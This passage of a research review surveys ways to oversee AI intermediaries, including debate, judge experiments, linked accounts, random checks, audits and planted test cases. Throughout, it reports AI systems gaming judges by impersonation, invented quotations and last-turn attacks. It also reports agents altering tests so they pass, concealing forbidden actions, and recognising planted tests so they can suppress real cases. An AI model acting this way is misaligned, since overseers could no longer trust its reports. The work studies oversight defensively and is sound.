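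Researchers can also give a model a fault on purpose and see whether an investigator finds it. AI agents that had the tool did better at this than agents using other methods, sometimes without seeing the data that had produced the fault. This kind of test checks whether the tool helps an overseer reach the right conclusion, which is closer to what fidelity requires than a good reconstruction is. However, deliberate faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, and an investigator who knows there is a fault will keep looking for longer.

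These tools are becoming more important because models may be revealing less in writing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, has therefore put less emphasis on explaining models completely and more on tools that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. The team also uses its methods to investigate incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, where it matters what the model was "thinking". Lindsey writes that as models reveal less, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations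 directly.

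## Two AI advisers who argue against each other

An overseer who relies on one AI assistant will often miss what it leaves out. A second assistant might notice the omissions, and would have a reason to report them if it gained by doing so. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two models argue against each other before a judge in a zero-sum game.

In the refund case, one model might argue that the rewritten code is ready to release because all forty tests pass. The other could win by pointing out that the agent altered two of them, which the manager can easily check. Debate can correct softening in the same way. If one model says that the agent "updated" two tests, its opponent gains by explaining what the update did.

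### How a debate works

In the simplest version:

1. Both models see the same question.
2. Each model gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner receives a reward, and the loser an equal penalty.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One model suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. Then the first model points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second answers that express passport service takes only two weeks. Since each statement can change the judge's mind, the debate should continue until one side has nothing useful to add.

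The debaters follow one line of argument to a point the judge can check, rather than listing everything that matters to the choice. This keeps a debate short even if the full case would be enormous. Suppose a model gives a count of the prime numbers below a billion, and its opponent disputes it. The first model must then give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and the opponent says which one is wrong. After about 30 halvings, they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

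In theory, a weak judge who checks one model's answer can settle only questions whose answers are easy to verify once found, a class that computer scientists call NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any question in PSPACE, a class that is thought to be much larger and that includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of moves. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, since real models and human judges are far from perfect.

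The researchers who proposed debate intended it mainly as a way to train models. If honest answers win more often, rewarding the winner should teach a model to answer honestly from the start. People could then use its answers without holding a debate each time.

The method proposed in "AI safety via debate" depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper treats this as something to test in each setting, and reports a test on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose them, one of which was arguing for a wrong digit. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not alter them, so the experiment tested slanted evidence rather than lies.

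### Why rivals reveal more than a single adviser

Economists had already studied advisers who can hide facts but cannot invent them. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that competition between such advisers can protect even a naive decision-maker.

Suppose the online shop's owner must decide how much to spend on repairs after an incident. The agent's supplier wants the owner to spend little, and a rival supplier wants the owner to spend a lot. Ten documents bear on the decision, four reassuring and six worrying. If the first supplier hands over only the four reassuring ones, the owner will spend too little, so the rival has a reason to produce the other six. The owner ends up with all ten without having to wonder what was missing. With only one supplier, the owner would have to assume that any withheld documents were worrying,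 as buyers do in Milgrom's earlier model of sellers who stay silent.

This works only if the rivals have the same documents and want different decisions. If all such agents share a flaw that would put the owner off buying any of them, neither supplier will mention it. In AI debate, the two sides always have opposed interests because only one can win, and they have much the same knowledge if they are copies of one model. But debaters can lie, which Milgrom and Roberts assumed the parties could not do, so debate also has to assume that lies are easy to refute.

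### Lies that nobody can locate

Sometimes both debaters know that an argument is false, but neither can find the mistake. Beth Barnes described such obfuscated arguments in 2020, after they came up in experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that this number isn't prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors.

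A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no factor in any of ten ranges, which together cover every value the smaller factor could have. One of those ten claims is false, and the honest debater has to guess which. If it guesses correctly, its opponent splits that range into ten more. After three rounds, the honest debater has a one in a thousand chance of having guessed correctly every time. If it has guessed wrong, the argument ends at a number that doesn't divide the original, and the judge sides with the dishonest debater.

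In one solution, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the debater has to write out its whole argument in a form that people could judge. This gives up much of the brevity that made debate attractive. The 2025 version keeps debates short by changing what each side has to do.

One debater, the prover, still splits its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, no longer has to find the false one and only gives the probability that each claim is true. The prover must then pick a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. It splits that claim further, and the game continues until it reaches something a person can judge. In the last round, a prover that has called a probability *p* too low receives

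*t* − *p*,

where *t* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A prover that has called it too high receives the opposite amount.

In the prime example, the estimator can say that each range has a 90% chance of containing no factor, and still say that the number isn't prime. If the prover doesn't know where the factor is either, it will pick a true claim nine times out of ten. Calling 90% too low then earns it, on average,

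0.9 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = 0.

Calling it too high also earns nothing. A dishonest prover can therefore profit only from a mistake that it knows how to find.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do this with computing power comparable to the prover's, provided each round has few claims. The estimator's effort grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims per round, so the factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.

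An honest prover needs more favourable conditions. It must have the correct answer to every smaller claim, and its argument must be stable, so that small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the conclusion. If each part has a probability of error of at most *ε*, the conclusion's must be at most *ρε*. The argument from ten ranges has a *ρ* of 10, because a 10% doubt about each range can make the conclusion certain to be false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a more stable example, a drug that two-thirds of studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so *ρ* is 4.

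The honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/*ρ*^(*d* + 1), where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. For three levels, this is 1/256 if *ρ* is 4 and 1/10,000 if *ρ* is 10. The estimator needs more computing power to keep a liar's winnings below such a small amount. A true argument that is too unstable will lose, which is safer than letting a false one win but could rule out many long chains of reasoning. However, the prover needs only one stable argument. To show that a number is prime, it could cite many runs of the fast test, since a few mistakes among them would not change the result.

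The theory is still unsettled. A July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by how earlier versions defined stability. One way to make an argument more stable is to support each claim with several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* (2026), a forum post, argues that a prover could offer evidence that only looks independent, such as five studies that all relied on one faulty instrument. Its author doesn't work on debate and notes that no specialist has checked the argument. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the first complete version of prover-estimator debate with trained language models and reported problems with its incentives, even though the rewards closely followed the theory.

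### Experiments with human judges

The first experiments with text used questions about long stories, and the results depended on who could read the story. In 2022, short debates didn't help people answer more accurately. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) then found that debates between people worked better than consultancy, which uses a single adviser, when the judge couldn't see the text. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) found a similar benefit with AI debaters, and human judges did better than AI ones. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) showed that training the debaters could also help. But *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found weaker and less consistent gains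 when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Some of the earlier benefit therefore probably came from debaters quoting the text, which showed judges parts of a story they couldn't read. *Confirmation bias* adds that human judges in earlier work on simple oversight methods probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

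*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. The researchers asked 507 people about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules). Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. The debaters and consultants were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and had to defend positions the researchers assigned. About half of the participants in each condition began with a false general belief about the topic.

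| What participants did | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate (simulated group vote) | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate (simulated group vote, with more weight for confident members) | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The researchers simulated the two voting results afterwards by treating participants' individual answers as votes within a group. The improvement after reading a debate is statistically significant, as are both improvements with simulated voting. Consultancy made no significant difference, which is understandable because the consultant argued for the false statement half the time.

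The evidence that debate is better than consultancy is weaker than these results suggest. In the ordinary debates, 38 of 92 people answered correctly before the debate and 53 (57.6%) did afterwards. With so few people, the true rate after debate could be anywhere from about 47% to 67%, so guessing could also explain the result. The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. It finished nine points ahead, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance in groups this small. Debate seems to have corrected many false beliefs, but 39 of the 92 people still answered incorrectly afterwards.

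More confident judges were right more often. Of all the people who read a debate, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61.3% chose correctly, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Discussing the debate after reading it did not improve the judges' scores, and the simulated votes scored highest.

### When AI judges benefit

Debate had mixed effects when Carro and colleagues used AI models as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance, and the model did about as badly after consultancy. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models already had many of the facts, so a debate gave them less new information than it would give a judge who has never seen the text under discussion.

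*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps an AI judge. A strong model solved a programming problem or visual puzzle and argued for its solution. In debate, but not in consultancy, a second copy of the model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. No model had to defend an answer it had assessed as wrong, so consultancy was a stronger alternative to debate than in many earlier experiments.

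The researchers scored the judge on how well it identified both correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approved everything would do badly.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Change from consultancy to debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points (+7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |
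| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

In the three pairings with large gains, judges approved fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more correct ones. The critic gave the judges something specific to check, such as an input that made the program fail.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. Once a critic had spoken, the share of cases in which the judges verified the solution also fell by tens of percentage points, and they summarised the critic's opinion instead. The patrol officers' commander in the Dutch study made a similar mistake when he accepted a suspect's name because it came from the intelligence department. We can't tell from the experiment which problem mattered more, because the two occurred together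 and in only two pairings. In a June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems and concluded that the judge must be above a certain level of ability for debate to help.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, so these judges benefited mainly from having an independent critic. A company that only wants to check finished work may not need to pay for a full debate.

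*AI Debaters Are More Persuasive When Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro et al., 2025) found that, on subjective questions, models persuaded judges more often when they defended the position they had favoured beforehand. This supports using debate if the models' beliefs are accurate. But when the models could choose a side, they tended to choose the one that matched the description of the judge's views. A debater that has learned to please the judge in this way is unlikely to correct a judge who starts out wrong.

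### Training models to win debates

A model that trains on thousands of debates can learn to say what persuades a particular judge, whether or not it is true. Researchers call this judge hacking. In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to critique the solutions. The judge was a weaker model without access to the correct answers.

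The solver became more accurate during training, and with the weaker judge it did better than a solver trained by consultancy. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In longer debates, it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

The solver could keep improving because the judge was still more likely to accept a correct solution than a wrong one. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. It is a terrible judge, but being right still triples the solver's chance of a reward. That might be acceptable to a developer who only wants a better solver, but not to an overseer who needs to know whether a particular solution is correct. Wells and colleagues also caution that their results come from one set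 of runs, and that they put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for consultancy.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had more success on harder problems. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If it accepted the solution six times, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. For comparison, they trained the same model without a critic.

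Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy declined. It learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or an approving critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver didn't develop these tricks, and the judge remained about as good at recognising correct solutions.

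| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
| --- | --- |
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Rewards based on the correct answers | 77.3% |

Stable accuracy matters more here than the two-point gain. Accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic but fell without one. On a task where nobody has the correct answers, developers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

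The critic's word limit ranged from 50 to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the normal result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. A limit also leaves the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake.

Instructions to be honest had little lasting effect on the critic. In most runs, the researchers told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But it received more reward when the judge rejected a solution, and by late in training it rarely admitted that a solution was correct. Reward could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore the instruction because correct solutions were easier to defend.

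The researchers then weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, and the critic began to invent quotations and falsely claim that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate, although the solver also began using bold type, capital letters and accusations. Elasky and colleagues may have found no benefit from rebuttals partly because they had not trained their critics to win, so the solver had fewer false claims to expose.

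In another experiment, a critic that received the correct answers during training learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. When Kenton and colleagues instead rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, it improved only slowly. An intermediary can therefore know the right answer, be rewarded for convincing the overseer of it, and still fail to do so.

Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found that untrained critics did no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, imitated training by generating many responses and keeping the most successful ones. They found that improving the critic as well as the solver had no measurable benefit, though more rounds of debate made the judge harder to exploit.

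*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* (2026) revisited the 2018 image experiment and added a comparison with consultancy. With a fixed judge, consultancy became less accurate as the adviser grew more capable, while debate's accuracy stayed about the same. But debate was barely better than averaging the judge's verdicts over random selections of pixels. When the judge was also trained, debate and consultancy were about equally effective. At least in these simple images, the opponent seems to have helped mostly by making a fixed judge harder to exploit, and less by guiding it through a complicated argument.

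### The judge's bias and the debaters' shared blind spots

Debate amplifies a judge's consistent errors because the debaters help choose what the judge sees. Suppose a judge gets 2% of simple factual disputes wrong. If those errors are random, a liar can expect to win about 2% of the time. But if the judge always gets disputes about time zones wrong, a liar who can steer the argument towards time zones could win nearly every debate. The opponent might steer the argument elsewhere, but only if it recognises the danger and the rules allow it to.

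*Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris et al., 2026) shows that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, as Carro and colleagues report. It suggests that a jury of different judges might reduce the risk. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, also treats systematic human error as a weakness in debate and offers a partial remedy.

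Carro and colleagues' experiments with AI juries show why the judges need to differ. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the correct view gave it up during discussion 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong view did so only 17.7% of the time. Forcing the panel to agree lowered its accuracy. A larger panel of identical judges was no more accurate than a small one. In panels of seven that mixed models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

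A better jury can't account for a fact that neither debater mentions. When Claude Opus 4.6 saw a coding agent take a solution from a project's history, it called this a routine step. Two copies of that model could argue about the agent's work without either mentioning where the solution came from. The jury might assume from their disagreement that they had covered everything important. Debaters from different developers would probably share fewer blind spots, but one might then be much more persuasive than the other.

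A debater can also slant the debate without affecting the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can often win with any of several sets of true statements, and can choose the one that serves another purpose. A critic of the refund code could win by describing either of the altered tests. If it always picks the one that makes a particular supplier look careless, the manager will be right to hold back the release but may also drop the supplier for no good reason. The opponent has little incentive to object, since the choice of example doesn't affect who wins.

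Holland and colleagues show how small distortions can add up in a mathematical version of debate, where one debater reports a long series of probabilities and the other may challenge any of them. The first debater can shift each report slightly in a chosen direction without making an error large enough to lose a challenge. Each shift carries almost no information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The proposed defence is to compare reports across several rounds to find a consistent lean, which limits this tactic but gives the judge more to check.

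## Checking an intermediary without reading everything

A single AI assistant may leave out something that matters, and so may two rival ones. But an overseer who can't read the original can still check parts of an account. A doctor who speaks no Spanish can have someone else listen to a recording of the consultation. The engineering manager can look up a single line of a transcript, or slip a case with a known answer into the intermediary's work. Each method misses some kinds of distortion, and some methods can leave the overseer more confident but no better informed.

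### Recording now and checking later

The most thorough method is one researchers used to study medical interpreters. Nápoles and colleagues recorded 32 visits to a public hospital clinic in California in 2005. Four bilingual coders, two of them doctors, went through the transcripts without knowing what kind of interpreter had been present. They returned to the tapes when needed to settle disagreements.

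| Interpreter | Visits | Segments of speech with an error | Omissions | Answers given for the patient or clinician |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professional, in person | 5 | 25% | 16% | 1% |
| Professional, by video | 22 | 23% | 16% | 1% |
| Untrained | 5 | 54% | 33% | 16% |

The untrained interpreters were four adult children and a nurse. They left out about twice as much as the professionals and were far more likely to answer a question themselves instead of passing it on, which is substitution. Working by video made little difference to the professionals. However, the comparison rests on five visits in two of the three groups, and the researchers did not assign interpreters at random. Doherty, Martschuk and colleagues (2022) warn in *An eye-movement analysis of overt visual attention during consecutive and simultaneous interpreting* that interpreting from a distance increases the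 risk of miscommunication, and that research on video links is still at an early stage.

Clinicians' ratings of the interpreting did not differ significantly between the three groups, although untrained interpreters made errors in twice as many segments. Patients rated the video interpreters highest, but gave in-person professionals and untrained interpreters the same average score. A hospital that relied on these ratings instead of the recordings could not have known that its in-person professionals made errors less than half as often as untrained interpreters.

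A later check can expose filtering, softening and substitution because the checker has the original. But it usually comes after the doctor has prescribed, so it is more useful for deciding which interpreters to keep than for protecting a particular patient. With AI agents, the recording usually exists already, and most of the effort goes into reading it.

### Back-translation

Questionnaire translators often use a check that takes less work. One person translates the questionnaire, another translates the result back into the original language, and the researchers compare the two versions they can read.

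Behr and Hanke (2019) give examples of back-translation catching one mistake and missing another. An English questionnaire mentioned charities' "campaigning", and the German version came back as "election campaigning", which exposed the mistake. In another item, "depressed" had become *depressiv*, a German word that is closer to the medical condition. It came back as "depressed", so comparing it with the original didn't reveal the problem. A poor back-translation can also suggest a mistake where there is none.

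Even a good back-translation produces many harmless differences. In *Translation and cross-cultural adaptation of the “Protocolo de Avaliação Miofuncional Orofacial MBGR”*, two translators independently put the English version of a Brazilian clinical assessment back into Portuguese. They differed on 444 of 1,618 items, mostly because they had chosen different words for the same thing. Comparison with the original revealed real misunderstandings, such as a phrase for sneezing in bursts that had become "uncontrolled sneezing", but someone had to sort these from the harmless differences. *Bridging language barriers in developing valid health policy research tools* recommends using several translators and a committee, and adds that the investigators need a strong understanding of both languages, which a doctor who needs an interpreter doesn't have.

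Back-translation helps each person in a consultation check only their own words. A doctor who says "stage IIIA" and gets back "initial stage" knows something went wrong. But when the patient's remark is translated back into Spanish, only the patient can compare it with the original. A manager can also ask a coding agent to restate the instructions it was given, and notice if a condition has disappeared. The method is much less useful for the agent's final report, because nobody could rebuild a transcript of several hundred pages from three sentences, however faithful they were.

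### A second interpreter

A second interpreter who listens to the same consultation can correct a mistake before the doctor acts on it, and can check what both people say. Hiring two interpreters roughly doubles the cost, so a hospital might reserve this for conversations about surgery or a terminal illness.

Two checkers can also help an overseer estimate how much they both missed. Suppose two people separately review a recording for omissions. The first finds 20, the second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's omissions, so the 15 on the second list are probably about half of the total:

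20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together the two lists contain 25, which leaves about five that are on neither list. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The overseer can do it without knowing Spanish, as long as someone matches up the two lists.

The estimate assumes that the checkers miss things independently. If two copies of one AI model both listed the same 20 omissions, the formula would give a total of 20, which implies that neither copy missed any. The overseer would be reassured even though the second copy had added nothing. Shared interests cause the same problem. An ambassador in Istanbul who hired a second dragoman to check the first could easily have hired the first one's cousin, who might have had the same reasons to leave things out.

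### Accounts that link each claim to the record

An account of an AI agent's work can also show the overseer where to look. If a summary lists two tests as "updated" and links to the edits, the overseer can open the links and see that the agent changed the expected answers after the tests failed.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produces accounts of this kind. Ordinary software, without a language model, first divides the record of a session into numbered pieces, each of which is either a paragraph the agent wrote or a command and its result. The software groups these pieces by what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it replied, and then by task. A language model then reads the organised record, picks out decisions the user should verify, and cites the pieces that support each finding.

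The researchers tested eight models on 100 real programming sessions in which a user had later objected to something the agent did, showing the models only what came before the objection. With the ordinary record, the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions, depending on the model. With the organised record, the range was 37% to 61%. Every model improved, by 3 to 12 percentage points, but even the best one cited no correct evidence in about two sessions out of five. Long records were harder, and for three of the models the average with the ordinary record fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third.

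In another experiment, which resembled the refund case, the researchers made 500 changes that contradicted the software's documentation but still passed all its existing tests. The organised record raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the changed lines from 0.46 to 0.67, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score for explaining what had changed stayed at 0.60, so a reader can get better at finding a change without getting better at understanding it.

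Sun and colleagues also added the system to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks based on real problems. In one, checks of an outside service had passed only because the software reused stored responses instead of contacting the service. Codex disclosed this only when it had the system. The same was true of the problems in the other four tasks, but five selected cases can't show how often the system would help in ordinary work.

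Links work well for detecting softening, because the overseer can compare the wording with the event. The overseer can also use them to find claims that have no evidence behind them, including some cases of substitution. Links don't show what the account leaves out, and an intermediary with an interest in the outcome could link only to evidence that favours one side.

### Interfaces for reviewing agents

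The readers in those experiments were models, but *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of how people review an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent used a web browser for tasks such as calculating how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes.

In the first study, 10 of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium question produced a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

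The second study compared three ways to summarise the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks also differed, so the gap may not be due to the format alone. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes the process easy to follow and can hide a mistake within a step.

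For the third study, the researchers combined a list of requirements and assumptions with links to highlighted text and screenshots in one interface, and compared it with the agent's plain record.

| | Plain record | New interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when participants recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

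With so few participants, the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The increase in misplaced confidence is also uncertain, but it has a plausible explanation. The new design made the agent's account easier to check, but it also put a green tick beside every requirement the agent had recorded as met, which made the agent's mistakes look more official.

The list of assumptions partly addresses the problem of filtering by showing the reader where the agent could have chosen differently. Participants still could not tell whether the agent had overlooked a better source. One said, about whether its search was complete, "I can't really check that."

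### Small checks with known odds

An overseer who checks a few details and finds no mistakes has some reason to trust the rest. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, calculate how much. They borrow a setup from computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. In their version, the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person who may make mistakes.

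Such a review has two error rates. The false-acceptance rate is the chance of accepting a false claim, and the false-rejection rate is the chance of failing to accept a true one. Extra checks lower the false-acceptance rate but raise the false-rejection rate, because a tired or careless reviewer gets more chances to fail a true claim.

Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule contains no conflicts. Before asking the model anything, the organiser lists 100 requirements, for example that a certain speaker's two sessions don't overlap. The organiser then picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the records. The organiser rejects the claim as soon as one check fails.

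If the schedule breaks just one requirement, each check has a 1% chance of landing on it. If the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly, the chance of exposing the conflict is at least 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%, per check. The chance that a false claim survives *n* checks is therefore at most

0.991*ⁿ*.

This falls below 5% only after 332 checks. But a reviewer who gets one check in ten wrong could easily reject a good schedule long before then. The organiser would do better to check all 100 requirements once.

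The refund code has the same difficulty. If the agent altered two of the 40 tests, the manager would have to compare 31 randomly chosen tests with their original versions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered test. The manager might as well compare all 40, which a program can do instantly.

Random checks work much better when a single error affects many of them. To check a model's multiplication of two large grids of numbers, a person can multiply the grids and the proposed answer by a random list of zeros and ones and see whether the results match. A wrong answer fails this test at least half the time. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, five such tests accept a wrong answer less than 3.3% of the time and a correct answer at least 91% of the time. These figures depend on assumptions about how reliably people and models perform, and nobody has yet tested them with human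 reviewers.

The limit on false acceptance holds however persuasive the model is, because the model can't influence which requirement comes next. A verifier that only asks questions and judges the answers has no such protection. In simulations, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 without any prescribed checks. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 6% of them, or 9% when Sonnet also knew it faced a smaller model. On a harder exam, where Sonnet was trying to answer correctly, Haiku's approval was no evidence that an answer was correct, since it accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers without a change and 25% of its right ones.

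### Audits of human understanding

Companies can also check whether anyone still understands the work. Bodkin and colleagues propose oral examinations in which auditors choose a project, study it and call in the people responsible at short notice. The meeting might last 90 minutes. The staff may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. At least one of them must be able to explain each important aspect, such as how the software works and why the team designed it that way. If they fail, the company pauses any release that depends on the project until they have fixed the problem.

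Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs that reviewers were paying less attention to public code from AI projects. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by 64% for changes with detectable AI use and by 54% for others. Among changes without detectable AI use, the share that received a human review held steady at around 80%. People apparently kept approving changes while commenting on less of the code. Fewer comments could also mean that the code needed less discussion, so the figures are a reason to investigate but don't prove that understanding has declined.

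Such an audit might have caught the refund problem, because a manager who knew only that "all forty tests pass" could not have explained how the new code limits refunds. But someone who had studied a misleading summary might give a fluent explanation that was wrong, and only an auditor who had looked at the code would notice. Auditors may use AI to prepare, so the same kind of summary could mislead them too. As with other audits, the auditors may also depend on the company, although random assignment and independent pay could help. Nobody has yet tried these audits at a leading AI company.

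### Planted cases

An overseer can test an intermediary by planting cases with known answers among the real ones. For example, they might insert a transcript in which an agent changes a failed test, then check whether the summariser reports it. Medical researchers have done something similar by recording interpreters in scripted consultations. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal, "oversight red-teaming", in which a company instructs an AI system to sabotage its research and checks whether the usual monitoring detects it.

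Suppose an intermediary suppresses one serious case in ten. The chance that it reports all of *n* planted cases is 0.9*ⁿ*, so the chance of exposing it is

1 − 0.9*ⁿ*.

If an intermediary suppresses one case in 10, an overseer needs 29 planted cases to have at least a 95% chance of catching a suppression. The chance is 94.8% with 28 cases and 95.3% with 29. If the intermediary suppresses one case in 100, the overseer needs 299.

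Planting known cases saves a lot of reading when serious incidents are rare. If one transcript in 1,000 contains a serious incident, a person would have to read about 29,000 randomly chosen transcripts to find 29 such incidents. An overseer who plants 29 cases already knows which ones to look for in the summaries.

One missed case does not prove bad intent. An honest intermediary that overlooks 2% of serious cases has a 44% chance of missing at least one of 29. The overseer should look at which cases it missed. If all of them would have embarrassed the intermediary's employer, carelessness is a less likely explanation.

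The calculation assumes that the intermediary treats each planted case like a real one and its omissions are independent. A model that recognises a test can report the planted case and still suppress real ones. For example, it might report every planted case it recognises and suppress one in ten of the others.

| Planted cases the model recognises | Chance that 29 cases expose it | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
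| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95% | 29 |
| Half | 77% | 59 |
| 90% | 25% | 299 |
| All | 0% | No number is enough |

The overseer usually doesn't know which row applies, so a perfect score could come from an honest model or from one that is good at spotting tests. The second possibility is realistic, because the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found signs that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. Overseers can make planted cases harder to recognise by using real incidents with the names and dates changed. They should also avoid planting so many that serious incidents become suspiciously common.

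### Choosing checks by the kind of distortion

| Method | Filtering | Softening | Substitution | If the intermediary wants to mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recording and later checking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Works if the checker is independent |
| Back-translation | In the overseer's own messages | Sometimes | In the overseer's own messages | Works if the back-translator is independent |
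| Second interpreter | Yes, unless both miss the same things | Yes | Yes | Works if their interests differ |
| Links to the record | No | Yes, if the overseer opens them | Often | Vulnerable to one-sided evidence |
| Review interface | Only for listed requirements and assumptions | Sometimes | Sometimes | Vulnerable if it relies on the agent's account |
| Small random checks | Only for requirements on the list | Only if the check settles a fact | Only if the check settles a fact | Works if the model can't influence the checks |
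| Comprehension audit | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Works if auditors study the original |
| Planted cases | Yes | Yes, if the overseer compares the wording | Yes | Fails if the model recognises the test |

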